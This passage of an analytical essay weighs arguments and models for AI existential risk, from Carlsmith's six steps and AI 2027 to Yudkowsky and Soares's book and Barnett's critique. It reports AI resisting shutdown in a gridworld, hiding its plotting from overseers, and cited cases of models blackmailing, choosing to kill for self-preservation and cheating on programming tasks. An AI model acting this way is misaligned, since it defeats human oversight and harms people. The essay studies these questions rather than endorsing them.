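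Tallinn made part of the argument concrete in another way. According to the follow-up discussion published by Bensinger, Tallinn and Yudkowsky, he was frustrated with clever people who dismissed worries about controlling AI as anthropomorphism, so he prepared a version set in a gridworld, a grid of squares that a program moves around in. The program just tries every possible sequence of moves, including ones that affect its off switch, and picks the one with the highest score. After seeing this, a well-known AI researcher stopped calling the problem silly and asked why anyone would give an AI the wrong goal.

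A toy model could make the motive for resisting shutdown clear to a sceptic, and Tallinn wanted one for the moment when an AI that has been plotting openly starts to hide its plotting. Yudkowsky divided the process into five stages, from a system that only repeats what has worked before to one that disguises its thoughts because it knows that people can inspect them. Tallinn could translate the first four into standard kinds of AI program, including one that searches ahead using a model of the world with people in it. He couldn't see how to write the fifth as a gridworld, and Yudkowsky agreed that it was much harder.

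Discussing a concrete proposal also revealed a disagreement that neither Shah nor Yudkowsky had been looking for. Shah proposed training an AI through debate, in which two copies of the same network answer a question and argue about it, a human judge picks the better answer, and training rewards the winner. The questions would begin with theorems and simple facts, move on to topics such as the minimum wage, and end with what to do next to save the world. Yudkowsky said he had found such schemes too abstract to consider. After Shah explained what would happen in each round, Yudkowsky objected on grounds of ability rather than safety.

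He didn't believe a network trained on text, and then on people's ratings of its text, would learn to do original science or engineering in time. In his story, people experiment with descendants of GPT-4 but never get them to design interesting new things by reasoning in writing. Meanwhile, a successor to MuZero that he called Living Zero learns continuously from games and the real world, and then destroys the world. Shah agreed that his simple version of debate would be too slow to compete, but thought training on text could eventually produce the deeper kind of reasoning.

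Events have favoured Shah on this point. Language models that reason in writing have found new proofs of famous theorems, and nothing like Living Zero did so before them. Yudkowsky did allow that a fairly small change in design might alter his prediction, and he said that such a system would then go wrong in the same ways as Living Zero. Developers have since added a lot of reinforcement learning, though mostly to the same basic kind of network.

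Yudkowsky had also asked what would be going on inside a text-trained model that could do science. Human scientists form hypotheses, notice where they fail and repair them to make better predictions. He suspected that a model with the same ability would contain something similarly goal-directed, and that people who imagined otherwise hadn't pictured any mechanism. Shah tried to describe one. The model might believe that there is a world outside the text and that claims about it can be true or false. It might also have ways to derive new claims from old ones, including claims about which actions would achieve a goal. Yudkowsky remarked that this was a lot for training to produce by chance. Models that can do some scientific work now exist, so researchers can look for the mechanism instead of imagining it.

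## Cowen's demand for a mathematical model, and what was offered

In spring 2023, the economist Tyler Cowen asked people who shared Yudkowsky's fears about AI for a mathematical model, rather than the stories that Shah and Yudkowsky had asked each other for. He first did so in a blog post titled "Model this!", a response to a paper claiming that natural selection favours AIs over humans (*Can we make sense of AI Doom?*, 2023). In May, he repeated the request on EconTalk, a podcast hosted by the economist Russ Roberts. According to the episode description, which Cowen (2023) reproduced in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, he thought people worried about AI needed a more convincing case and were too willing to give up freedom to reduce a risk that is far from certain.

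A forum post, *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk*, transcribes the main passages of Cowen's remarks. Cowen said he had asked many well-informed people whether anyone had a mathematical model of how the world is supposed to end. He said there are many models for COVID and climate change, which people can look at, decide whether they like, and test against data. For AGI, he said, some 20 years of serious discussion had not produced "a single model". He invited people worried about AGI to show their models so that others could discuss the assumptions.

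A simple epidemic model shows why this is attractive. Suppose that each infected person infects 2.5 others when nobody is immune. Once a share v of the population is immune, each case leads to only 2.5(1 − v) new ones, so the epidemic starts to shrink when v passes 60%. The model describes a mechanism, because it derives the 60% from how infections spread and from one number that epidemiologists can estimate by counting cases. If the epidemic is still growing when 80% of people are immune, something in the model is wrong.

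### Replies to the challenge

Some readers thought Cowen had ignored existing work. One of them listed Ajeya Cotra's estimate of when developers could afford to train a human-level AI, Tom Davidson's model of how quickly progress would then accelerate, David Roodman's model of runaway economic growth, and Hanson's models of automation. Another reader pointed out that the AI doesn't kill anyone in any of these. The first replied that they do cover AI transforming the economy, and asked whether Cowen accepted that part.

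He seems to accept at least some of it. A podcast from the Cato Institute names him among hundreds of signatories of a statement that AI may become radically more powerful over the next ten years. He found the step from powerful AI to catastrophe missing. The first reader suggested a simple game theory model for that step, in which an AI that maximises the wrong thing and has technology advanced enough to get rid of people does so. The conclusion follows easily, but a sceptic would dispute both assumptions.

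The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who has answered Cowen at length several times, ran into the same difficulty. He thought that something much smarter and faster than people, which can copy itself and which somebody will give a goal, will by default end up in control, and that this basic argument needed no detailed forecast. When Cowen later predicted that self-interested AIs would trade in markets of their own, Mowshowitz asked what would happen after that, as people handed more and more resources to whichever AIs competed best. He wanted to model this, as Cowen often asks people to do, but couldn't see how to avoid assuming the conclusion.

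Suppose that AIs start with 1% of the world's wealth, and that their wealth grows by 10% a year while everyone else's grows by 3%. The AIs will own half of it after about 70 years. If both grow at 3%, their share never changes. The result therefore depends on the growth rates, which the modeller has to guess. That is a fairly weak excuse for not offering a model, because Cowen had asked to see the assumptions. Once somebody has written down "10% against 3%", an economist can ask what would keep the gap open for 70 years.

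Another reply resembled Yudkowsky's question to Hanson about how anyone could have foreseen human intelligence. One commenter imagined somebody asking, ten million years ago, for a model of the threat that the descendants of chimpanzees might pose to the descendants of ground sloths. The two animals lived on different continents, a sloth could crush a chimpanzee, and no trend in the data suggested a threat. Foreseeing the danger would have required a speculative story about the invention of weapons. The example is a good reason not to treat the lack of a model as evidence of safety, though it doesn't make any particular speculative story more reliable.

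A reader of the forum post built a small simulation in which AIs become better aligned at first, then rapidly less aligned once their skill at deception exceeds people's ability to oversee them. The reader sent it to Cowen and reported that he said, roughly, that it was cool but not evidence. That seems fair, because although the simulation has a mechanism, nobody had measured the quantities in it. Another commenter thought any mathematical model would be a "pretense of knowledge", since nobody knows what preferences an AGI would have.

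### Carlsmith's six steps

The most influential work anyone offered was Carlsmith's 2021 report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which predates Cowen's challenge. It divides one route to catastrophe into six steps and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones have happened.

| Step, by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AIs that make plans and understand their strategic situation | 65% | 65% |
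| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of those in use seek power in ways that cause over a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys most of humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

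Carlsmith therefore put the risk at about 5%. Modest changes to the individual probabilities change this product a lot. Raising each of the first five by ten percentage points gives 12%, and lowering each by ten points gives 1.8%. Assigning 90% to all six steps gives 53%, although 90% for a single step doesn't sound very different from Carlsmith's 80%.

Carlsmith later raised the estimate to about 10%. Bates, whose essay *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* builds on the six steps, could not find any published account of which steps had changed. Doubling the probability of the third step would have been enough to produce the increase, and so would smaller increases spread over several steps. Writing the steps down is useful mainly because it lets readers tell such different changes of mind apart.

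Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Carlsmith worked, asked outside reviewers for their own probabilities. Their overall estimates ranged from less than 0.001% to nearly 80%. By comparing figures, two reviewers can find the step where they disagree, rather than only disagreeing about whether AI is dangerous. But the list of steps doesn't settle who is right. Carlsmith argues for each probability in his report, and a reader who finds his arguments weak can enter a lower number without contradicting the calculation.

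*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* turned the six steps into an interactive program in the modelling tool Analytica. A user moves a slider for each step and sees the resulting probability. The example settings give 0.37%, and the reviewers' median is 9.15%. A few reviewers have no total because they were reluctant to accept the six steps as the right way to divide the problem. The program also fits a distribution to the reviewers' estimates to show how widely they vary.

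The program's most unusual feature is that users can give weight to general doubts about the whole approach. According to the article, people often say that they can't find a particular flaw in an argument for AI risk, but that arguments this abstract are fairly often wrong in unexpected ways. Superforecasters, who have good records at predicting world events, kept their lower estimates of AI risk even after long discussions with AI experts, and even though the two groups agreed on many forecasts about AI itself. For example, if a user gets 9% from the six steps and 1% from such general considerations, and counts the steps three times as much, the weighted average is 7%.

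This usefully makes a vague doubt explicit, but the user still has to choose the weight. The article's example of a successful model comes from a dispute over what to do with old oil platforms off Santa Barbara. Twenty-two organisations had failed to agree for decades, and after they started using a model, 20 of them agreed on a plan. Engineers can find out what it costs to remove a platform, and biologists can count the fish around it. Much less information of that kind is available for a model of AI catastrophe.

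Samuel Dylan Martin nonetheless argued that the program might meet Cowen's demand. In an exchange in *All of Joe Brenton's Comments + Replies*, Martin pointed out that it goes through causal steps in order, and that more detailed models could supply some of the inputs. Defenders also compared it with nuclear war. Physicists have excellent models of how a bomb explodes, but nobody has a good equation for whether a government will decide to build one, and nobody concludes that nuclear war has never been modelled. This standard is sensible, but it leaves a large gap in the AI case, because the third step is a technical question about what training produces and still rests on judgement.

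### The average risk and the typical risk

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, a 2022 essay contest entry, Bates used the same steps to reach a much lower figure. The contest's sponsor, a grant-maker called the Future Fund, had put the chance of catastrophe at 15% if AGI arrived, and said that lowering this estimate to 3% would greatly change its plans. Bates concluded that the best estimate was 1.6% and that the true risk was more likely than not below 3%.

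Bates's 1.6% is surprising because the respondents weren't optimists. Bates surveyed 42 people from communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. Multiplying the average answers gives 18.7% for the whole group and 29.6% for the experts. Bates reached 1.6% by treating each step as a spread of possible values instead of a single average, and then looking at how the combinations were distributed. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had developed this method to study the Drake equation, which estimates the number of civilisations in the galaxy by multiplying several very uncertain factors. *Can we make sense of AI Doom?* mentions that the writer Rohit Krishnan had proposed a Drake equation for AI doom.

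For example, suppose that a risk requires two unrelated steps to happen, and that we think each step's probability is equally likely to be 90% or 10%. The four combinations give risks of 81%, 9%, 9% and 1%. The risk is 9% or less in three of the four, so we probably live in a low-risk world. But the average risk is 25%, which is also what we get by multiplying the two average probabilities of 50%. One low factor is enough to make a product small, so most combinations have a low risk, while a few high ones keep the average up.

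Someone who has to bet before learning which combination is real should use 25%. For the same reason, if the survey answers for different steps are independent, combining them can't bring the average below 18.7%. Bates's 1.6% describes a typical combination, so calling it the best estimate of the risk is misleading. The distribution still suggests that research to find out which world we live in could be very valuable, and Bates recommends studying how likely alignment is to be easy.

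The result also depends on the steps being independent. If both steps in the example depend on one fact, such as whether AIs are easy to align, their probabilities will both be high or both be low. Only 81% and 1% remain possible, and the average rises to 41%. Bates states this assumption openly, writing that the result follows if AI risk resembles a series of weighted coin tosses that must all come up heads. The statistics are sound given that structure, so a critic now knows to dispute whether AI risk has it.

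### Too many steps

Yudkowsky's objection to it, which he calls the multiple-stage fallacy, is that anyone can make an event look improbable by dividing it into enough stages and giving each a reasonable-sounding probability. His example is an August 2015 forecast in which the statistician Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages. Silver gave Trump an even chance at each stage, which made his overall chance about 2%, but Trump won the nomination.

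One surprise doesn't refute a 2% forecast, but the stages had a real problem. A candidate who has survived five of them is evidently much stronger than he looked at the start, so his chance of surviving the sixth should be well above a half. People tend to forget this when they estimate the last few probabilities. They also avoid figures like 98%, which feel overconfident, and the product of many steps at 80% quickly becomes small. A list of steps also describes only one route to an event that may have several. A commenter on Cowen's challenge made this complaint about Carlsmith's steps, saying that a chain in which everything has to happen didn't feel right for AI risk.

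Multiplying the probabilities of several steps is valid, because the probability that A and B both happen is always the probability of A times the probability of B given A. Forecasters can answer the objection by estimating the probability of B as if A had already happened. If AIs had already caused a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, that would mean alignment was hard and companies used the AIs anyway, which would make a complete loss of control more likely than it seems today. But such a disaster would also frighten governments into acting, which would make a complete loss of control less likely. A forecaster has to consider both effects, and it isn't obvious that people who use several steps err in only one direction.

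Bates also asked survey respondents for the overall risk directly, which allows a rough check. The average direct answer was 23.2%, against 18.7% for the product of the steps. Among the experts, it was 39.1% against 29.6%. So the steps lowered the estimate by about a fifth for all respondents and a quarter for the experts. Reviewers who use the same steps differ from each other by much more than that. But the respondents answered both kinds of question in one sitting, and may have tried to make their answers agree.

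Defenders of high estimates can also use the technique to argue that survival is unlikely. Suppose that humanity survives only if six things go right, such as developers noticing the danger in time and rivals agreeing to slow down. If each has a probability of 80%, survival has a probability of 26%. Any reason to distrust this method of calculation applies equally to Carlsmith's. A reader who accepts both calculations needs to explain why their results conflict. Usually, one of the lists treats something as necessary when it isn't.

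### An economist's model

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, supplied something much closer to the kind of paper Cowen reads. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, imagines a society that can give up some of its consumption now to lower the chance of extinction later. If s is the share of income it spends on this, the best choice satisfies

s/(1 − s) = η × δ × V.

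Here η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, δ is the risk of extinction, and V is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, or roughly 180 years of average consumption. If η is 0.01 and δ is 1%, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%, so it would be worth spending nearly 2% of income.

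Jones considers that a cautious calculation. In the fuller version, the risk is again 1%, spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable risk. Even if future generations are given no value, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. By Jones's formula, this would cut the risk from 1% to about 0.67%. If the initial risk is only 0.5%, the best share falls to 8.3%. Spending nothing is best mainly when the risk is low and spending is ineffective.

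Jones's model is a mechanism for choosing a budget, and it produces a result that few people would have guessed from the inputs. But it takes the 1% risk as an assumption, and none of its equations describe what an AI wants or how it might escape control. Jones notes that the same framework could apply to asteroids. An economist can use the model to criticise someone who accepts a 1% risk and wants to spend nothing, but someone who thinks the risk is one in a billion can accept every equation and ignore the conclusion. The figure for how much spending reduces the risk is also a guess, since no one has measured it.

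Jones takes the danger seriously. In a podcast described by Stanford GSB (2026), he said that people were creating a superintelligence more powerful than themselves, and "Maybe it doesn't end well." Speaking to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Cowen criticized a different model of Jones's, in which economic growth depends mainly on population, as "far too much a one-factor model". He argued that many regions had gained a larger effective population without becoming more innovative, and that the quality of the best people and institutions matters more. Whether or not he was right, he wanted critics to argue about AI risk in the same way, by naming the missing variable and pointing to places where the model fails.

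### A scenario with dates

In April 2025, a group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published a different kind of concrete model. *AI 2027* is a month-by-month story about a fictional company, OpenBrain, that uses its AIs to do AI research. OpenBrain has an AI that outperforms the best human programmers by March 2027, and superintelligence by the end of the year. In one ending, the company races on and its AIs kill nearly everyone in 2030. In the other, it slows down and a very small group of people keeps control of the AIs.

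AI 2027 was an attempt to predict as concretely as possible. The writers thought that writing a complete story would make them notice questions left out of a general argument, and they invited others to write competing scenarios. They did not claim that 2027 was certain. Kokotajlo's median forecast was 2028 when the scenario appeared, and some of the other writers expected the main events later.

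A separate forecast contained the reasoning behind the dates. One of its methods extends METR's figures for the length of task that AIs can complete to the point where an AI could replace a top programmer. In one version the length doubles at a steady rate, and in another each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The forecasters argued that progress should speed up because an AI that can manage a one-month project needs few new skills to manage a two-month one.

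The two versions look alike at first. Suppose that an AI can do one-hour tasks today and that the first doubling takes 4.5 months.

| Months from now | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% faster |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 22 hours | 48 hours |
| 30 | 100 hours | 1,400 hours |
| 40 | 470 hours | 1.9 million hours |

On the accelerating curve, infinitely many doublings take a total of 4.5/0.1, or 45 months, so the task length becomes infinite within four years.

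In June 2025, a physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long technical critique, objecting that the forecasters had given little justification for this curve, that it fitted METR's past measurements poorly, and that it made the starting point almost irrelevant. The numbers above illustrate the last complaint. An AI that starts with one-hour tasks reaches tasks of about 2,000 hours, a working year, in 31 months, and one that starts with one-*second* tasks reaches them in 41 months. It is hard to believe that a machine 3,600 times less capable would be only ten months behind. With steady doubling, the first would take about 50 months and the second about 103.

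Eli Lifland, who led the forecast, accepted some of the criticisms and corrected errors, but argued that the dates also rested on considerations outside the model. In December 2025, the group published a new model that put the full automation of programming a few years later than the old one had, mostly because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point. Cowen praised titotal's critique and argued that the group should have submitted its work to a journal. Mowshowitz found this a strange lesson. Someone replied that anonymous reviewers could have caught the errors before publication. They could have, but publishing the model openly had brought a detailed critique in less than three months, and few journals could have provided one that quickly.

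By December 2026, readers can check some of the dated claims. The writers expected AI agents to score 85% on a standard programming test by mid-2025, but the best public score then was about 75%. They graded their own predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had run at roughly two thirds of the scenario's pace. In the scenario, the Chinese government starts to merge its companies' AI research into a single national project in mid-2026, but no such merger is publicly known to have begun.

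The claim about research speed has held up better. In the scenario, OpenBrain's AIs have roughly doubled the pace of its algorithmic progress by the start of 2027. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which is close, though the two figures don't measure quite the same thing. If AI caused only 80% of the acceleration, as METR tentatively estimated, it raised the pace by a factor of about 1.7. The scenario's decisive events are still in the future, and the ending in which everyone dies depends on what goals the AIs acquire, which no dated claim has tested yet.

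### Linda the bank teller

A scenario this detailed is very unlikely to come true as written. If a scenario contains 20 events, and each has an 80% chance given the earlier ones, the whole scenario has about a 1% chance. Readers may still find it more believable than the bare claim that AI could be dangerous.

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this tendency in 1983. They described a woman called Linda, who was 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She had studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and had joined antinuclear demonstrations. They asked 142 students whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second can't be more probable, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. But 85% of the students chose it. Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the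 conjunction fallacy.

People make this mistake about the future as well. In 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 professional forecasters to estimate the probability of one of two events in the following year. One was a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. The other was a Soviet invasion of Poland *and* such a break. The average estimate was 0.14% for the break alone and 0.47% for the invasion and break together. An invasion supplies a reason for the break, so the combination is easier to imagine.

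Some psychologists think the Linda problem exaggerates the error, because people may take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. Wording does affect how often people make the error. In a similar problem about heart attacks, 65% of people made it when Tversky and Kahneman asked for percentages, but only 25% did when they asked for the number of people out of 100. But the forecasters never saw the two versions side by side, so such a reading can't explain their answers.

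A story can also give someone a good reason to raise an estimate. A forecaster who had never thought of Poland might learn from the story that relations could break down in more ways than they had realised. They should then raise their estimate for a break in relations, but keep their estimate for the detailed story lower than that. Similarly, *AI 2027* could reasonably persuade someone that a company might automate its own research before outsiders notice, but it gives them no reason to expect the particular sequence of events at OpenBrain.

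### Vague or far-fetched

Critics can therefore call an argument that AI is dangerous vague if it is general, and far-fetched if it includes a story. Cowen came close to making both criticisms in 2023. In March, he wrote that the right response to AI risk was "radical agnosticism", since every specific scenario is unlikely. In May, he complained that nobody had produced a model of how the world would end, though any such model would have to describe specific scenarios.

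Mowshowitz pointed out a gap in the first position. If fifty routes to disaster each have a 1% chance, and no two can happen together, the disaster has a 50% chance, even though a critic could correctly call each route unlikely. A good future can also come about by many specific routes, each of them unlikely. Agnosticism about the details therefore supports neither side until somebody decides how to weigh the two sets of routes, the same problem the counting arguments had.

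Calling an argument vague is fair when nobody can find a step in it to disagree with, as with "AI will be too powerful to control." Carlsmith's argument is specific enough that a critic can reject its third step and explain why, whatever one thinks of his 5% estimate. More equations would add little unless they came with new information about what training produces.

An implausible detail in a story matters if changing it would change the outcome. If *AI 2027* had left out the merger of Chinese AI companies, OpenBrain would still have had strong rivals and the story could have ended the same way, so mocking that detail doesn't answer the scenario's main claim. Titotal's complaint about the accelerating curve, however, was aimed at a detail the story needs. If the speed of AI research had only doubled and then stayed there, people would have had years longer to discover that the AIs had the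 wrong goals, and the worst ending would have been much easier to avoid. Yudkowsky and Soares, who put a fictional AI in their 2025 book, have also been criticized for far-fetched details, which they say their conclusion doesn't need.

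## Predicting the outcome without the path

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, it will kill everyone on Earth. They don't claim to know which company will build it, in what year, or how it will kill people. They think the outcome is predictable without these details. If they are right, the argument doesn't need the details a critic might ask for.

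*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls questions about the route to an outcome "hard calls", because small changes in the world could lead to very different answers. Some questions about the outcome itself are "easy calls", as Steven Adler explains in a review of the book, because a system can settle into the same final state whichever route it takes. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), the easy call about AI is that people who build a superhuman one will, by default, lose control of it.

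Quirk quotes two of the book's examples in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* If you drop an ice cube into hot water, you can't work out where each molecule will be in ten minutes, but you know the ice will melt. If you buy a lottery ticket, you don't know which numbers will come up, but you can be nearly certain that you won't win. Yudkowsky and Soares give another example on the book's website, in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* They couldn't predict the moves of Stockfish 17, a leading chess program, without being as good at chess as it is, but they could easily predict that it would beat them.

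### What makes an easy call easy

These predictions are safe because of what people already know about ice, lotteries and chess. Physicists have tested the laws that make ice melt. A lottery that draws six numbers from 49 has 13,983,816 possible combinations, and the organisers make sure that each is equally likely.

Chess has a long record of results. Chess organisations turn results into ratings, and a player whose rating is D points below an opponent's has an expected score of

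1/(1 + 10^(D/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. With a gap of 800 points, this is 1/101, or about 1%. Nobody has to foresee a single move to use the formula, but it works only because the ratings summarise a great many games under the same rules. If Stockfish had never played anyone, its programmers could still argue that a program that examines millions of positions a second ought to win. They would have much less reason to be sure.

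No such record exists for conflicts between humanity and a superintelligence. Matthew Barnett, a researcher who has criticised this argument for years, questioned the assumptions behind the chess comparison in 2024. Chess has two players, and one can win only if the other loses. Barnett asked why all humans should count as one player and all AIs as the other, why their interests should be completely opposed, and whether the AI would want to win. He also asked whether "winning" meant getting more resources than us or killing everyone.

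In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares partly answer the question about wanting by defining it in terms of behavior. In a passage that Lawfare quotes, they describe Stockfish as "wanting" to win when it defends its pieces, lays traps and ends up winning. By this definition, training an AI to succeed at difficult tasks also trains it to want things, whether or not it feels anything. But we can't use the definition to predict what a trained AI will want. We know what Stockfish wants because its programmers specified which positions count as wins.

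Chess players also start with equal forces. Even Stockfish would lose to a good amateur if it had to start without its queen and both rooks. An AI would start out in data centres that people own and can switch off, and how much this would handicap it depends on facts about the world that we can't learn from chess. The chess example does work against a critic who refuses to worry until somebody explains exactly how an AI would defeat us. Someone who could foresee all of Stockfish's moves wouldn't lose to it, and being unable to foresee them doesn't protect a player from losing.

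The lottery example resembles what the book says about goals. Yudkowsky and Soares write that a mature AI's preferences will be "practically impossible to predict, and vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own". On this view, the particular preferences are hard to predict, like the winning numbers, while a mismatch with ours is easy to predict, like losing. But a lottery's organisers try to give every combination the same chance, and AI developers try to favour some goals over others. The example supports the book's claim only if the developers' efforts make little difference, which the counting arguments about goals failed to show.

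### One story about Sable

The middle part of the book is a story about Sable, an AI built by a fictional company called Galvanic. The story includes a global pandemic and ends in human extinction. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which accompanies a video version of the story, notes that Sable has some abilities that leading models lacked at the time, such as reasoning in raw numbers instead of words.

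Yudkowsky and Soares say in *Resources for Part II*, on the book's website, that their story "isn't a prediction". They accept that such a detailed sequence of events is very unlikely. In *Why did you pick this setup?*, they say they set the story in the near future because it was easier to write, not because they are confident that superintelligence will arrive soon. They think the real future will be stranger than any story a reader would believe.

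They also sketch three other ways it could begin. A breakthrough in long-term memory or lifelong learning might make AIs much more intelligent. Progress might stall for years, until somebody finds a better algorithm. Or AI might spread gradually through the economy, with people patching each problem as it appears, until one day the AIs could take over if they worked together. They say that ten or a hundred stories might be more convincing than one, but that their case rests on the arguments in the first part of the book.

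This is a sensible use of a story, and it means a critic can't refute the book by finding an unlikely event in Sable's rise. But more stories of this kind would help less than Yudkowsky and Soares suggest. The three alternative beginnings differ in how AI becomes powerful, but in all of them the AI ends up with aims that conflict with ours. Suppose it is 99% certain that some route will lead to extremely powerful AI, but only 50% likely that such an AI would have conflicting aims. The chance of the bad ending is then about 50%, however many routes there are. Levins's advice about models applies here too, since agreement among stories is informative only if they don't all share the disputed assumption.

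Yudkowsky and Soares invite unconvinced readers to write an equally detailed story in which everything goes well. In their experience, the AI in such stories is unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically weak. The exercise could expose a vague hope, as Yudkowsky's questions to Shah were meant to do. But the two sides disagree about whether AI is easy to align, so a reader who calls the optimistic story unrealistic assumes an answer that the story was supposed to test.

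### Positions in the sky before the impact

Barnett made the main objection to this style of prediction in May 2024, in a comment on a post about MIRI's communications strategy. Several people at MIRI seemed to put the chance of human extinction from AI this century above 80% unless the world paused AI development. Barnett put it below 20%. He argued that a model of the world that supports such a sweeping claim should also yield novel predictions about what will happen *before* the end. He thought MIRI had rarely made any, and he called Yudkowsky's reply that endpoints are easier to predict a "cop-out".

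A defender replied that scientists can make reasonable predictions about the climate in 2100 without knowing the weather two months from now. Barnett answered that this compares an average with the weather on one particular day, and that the climate in 2100 should instead be compared with the climate in 2040, which is no harder to predict.

Another commenter argued that knowing the outcome usually lets people predict something about the path, though not everything. Scientists who forecast the climate of 2100 nearly always also have forecasts for 2040 and 2070. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where in the sky it will appear next month, though perhaps not its colour. People who expected COVID to infect millions within five months also had some idea of how many cases there would be after two months.

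The best counterexample from MIRI's defenders was a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute. Nobody can predict when it will decay, and after a minute there is an even chance that it hasn't. After an hour, the chance that it is still intact is 1 in 2⁶⁰, or about one in a billion billion, so its later state is easier to predict than its earlier one.

But the same theory also makes predictions that people can check within minutes. Out of a million such atoms, about 500,000 should decay in the first minute and 250,000 in the second. If a physicist counted only 10,000 decays in the first minute, we would stop trusting the forecast for the hour. The example shows that an outcome can be easier to predict than the particular path to it, but it also supports asking a theory for some earlier prediction that could turn out to be wrong.

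One commenter offered flight as a better comparison. Leonardo da Vinci could tell from birds that flight was possible, before anyone knew what a working aircraft would look like. Similarly, human brains show that intelligence is possible, and there is little reason to think they are the best possible brains. Barnett agreed that superintelligence is possible and could be dangerous, but said this is a much weaker claim than an 80% probability of extinction.

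The book's theory has implications for weaker AIs. If training gives AIs goals that nobody intended, some of those goals should show up early. If greater ability makes them more dangerous, the worst failures should become more serious as models improve. Duncan Sabien, who defends the book, says such predictions are coming true, and cites emergent drives, deception, hacking and brittle proxies (measures that stop matching what people want once an AI pursues them hard). These predictions are a real answer to the charge that MIRI predicted nothing, but they are far less precise than the astronomer's because they don't specify how often the failures should occur, how quickly they should get worse, or which results would count against the theory.

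MIRI had given a reason to expect limited evidence. In the post Barnett was answering, MIRI said that demos can't really show the capabilities that worry it most, and that "by the time they can, it will be too late". It also supported other people's efforts to demonstrate precursors. So MIRI accepts that precursors may be observable, though it doesn't expect to see a small-scale version of the disaster first.

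### Unfalsifiable for one side or both?

Kokotajlo, who later led *AI 2027*, objected to calling MIRI's theory unfalsifiable. In his view, evidence tests a theory only against an alternative. If "AI will behave well and then kill us" and "AI will behave well and keep behaving well" predict the same observations until it is too late, neither can be tested against the other. That is unfortunate, but it isn't a reason to prefer the optimistic theory.

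A commenter answered that the relation isn't always symmetrical. A blue sky refutes the theory that the sky is green, but not the theory that it could be green or some other colour. Only the second theory is unfalsifiable in the usual sense, because it rules nothing out.

Both positions are partly right, as an example with probabilities shows. Suppose a bold theory gives an observation a 90% chance, a vague one gives it 50%, and we start out thinking the theories equally likely. If we make the observation, the bold theory's probability rises to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5), or 64%. If we don't, it falls to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or 17%. The result depends on both theories, as Kokotajlo says. But the bold theory gains probability when its prediction succeeds because it would have lost probability had the prediction failed, and a theory that allows every outcome gets little credit for being right.

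Kokotajlo also thought the critics had forgotten some of the history. People who worried about AGI had predicted that it was coming while most others denied it. As the evidence accumulated, the others accepted that prediction, then complained that the remaining one, that everyone would die, couldn't be tested. He has a point, and MIRI deserves credit for taking powerful AI seriously early on. But that success gives much less support to claims about what a powerful AI will want than to the prediction that AI would become powerful, which Barnett also accepts.

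A claim can also be true but hard to test. In 1960, nobody could safely test the claim that an all-out nuclear war would kill hundreds of millions of people. Analysts could still be fairly confident in it, because they could check its parts separately, such as what one bomb does to a city and how many bombs each side had. In another discussion of falsifiability, a commenter suggested being suspicious of claims that are both practically untestable and held with high confidence. This seems the fairest version of Barnett's complaint. Being hard to test doesn't make the book's conclusion less likely to be true, but it makes the certainty in the title harder to justify.

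### Human drives or alien drives

Barnett developed the criticism with Erdil and Besiroglu, two colleagues at Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs with AI. Their *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) argues that the book offers parables instead of a testable theory. They ask for a theory that makes predictions about earlier systems and is supported by evidence, and accept that it would be unreasonable to ask for an actual hostile superintelligence. They point out that the chapter on why AIs would have the wrong goals has a long dialogue between two aliens and several vignettes about an imaginary AI called Mink, but almost no research on real models.

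They also write that if the book's theory were right, we would expect to catch today's AIs plotting to kill everyone, and that we rarely if ever do. This seems to conflict with the title of their essay, because a theory that has failed a test is falsifiable. Their position is consistent if they mean that the original theory made a prediction and its defenders reinterpreted the theory when the prediction failed. They suspect this, but they also allow that the theory may always have been too vague to fail a test.

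The nearest thing they found to evidence was in the book's online appendix, which lists six kinds of bad behaviour:

- Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 blackmailed people and schemed in tests.
- Several models chose to kill a person to preserve themselves in a hypothetical scenario.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on programming tasks.
- Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler".
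- ChatGPT became extremely flattering after an update.
- Chatbots drove some users into delusion, psychosis and suicide.

Yudkowsky and Soares wrote that the behaviours on this list are just what they would expect if AIs have "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues reply that every item is recognisably human, since people blackmail, cheat and flatter one another, and Hitler was a person. They conclude that the list better supports a theory of "human drives", and add that such behaviour is rare in AIs, as it is in people.

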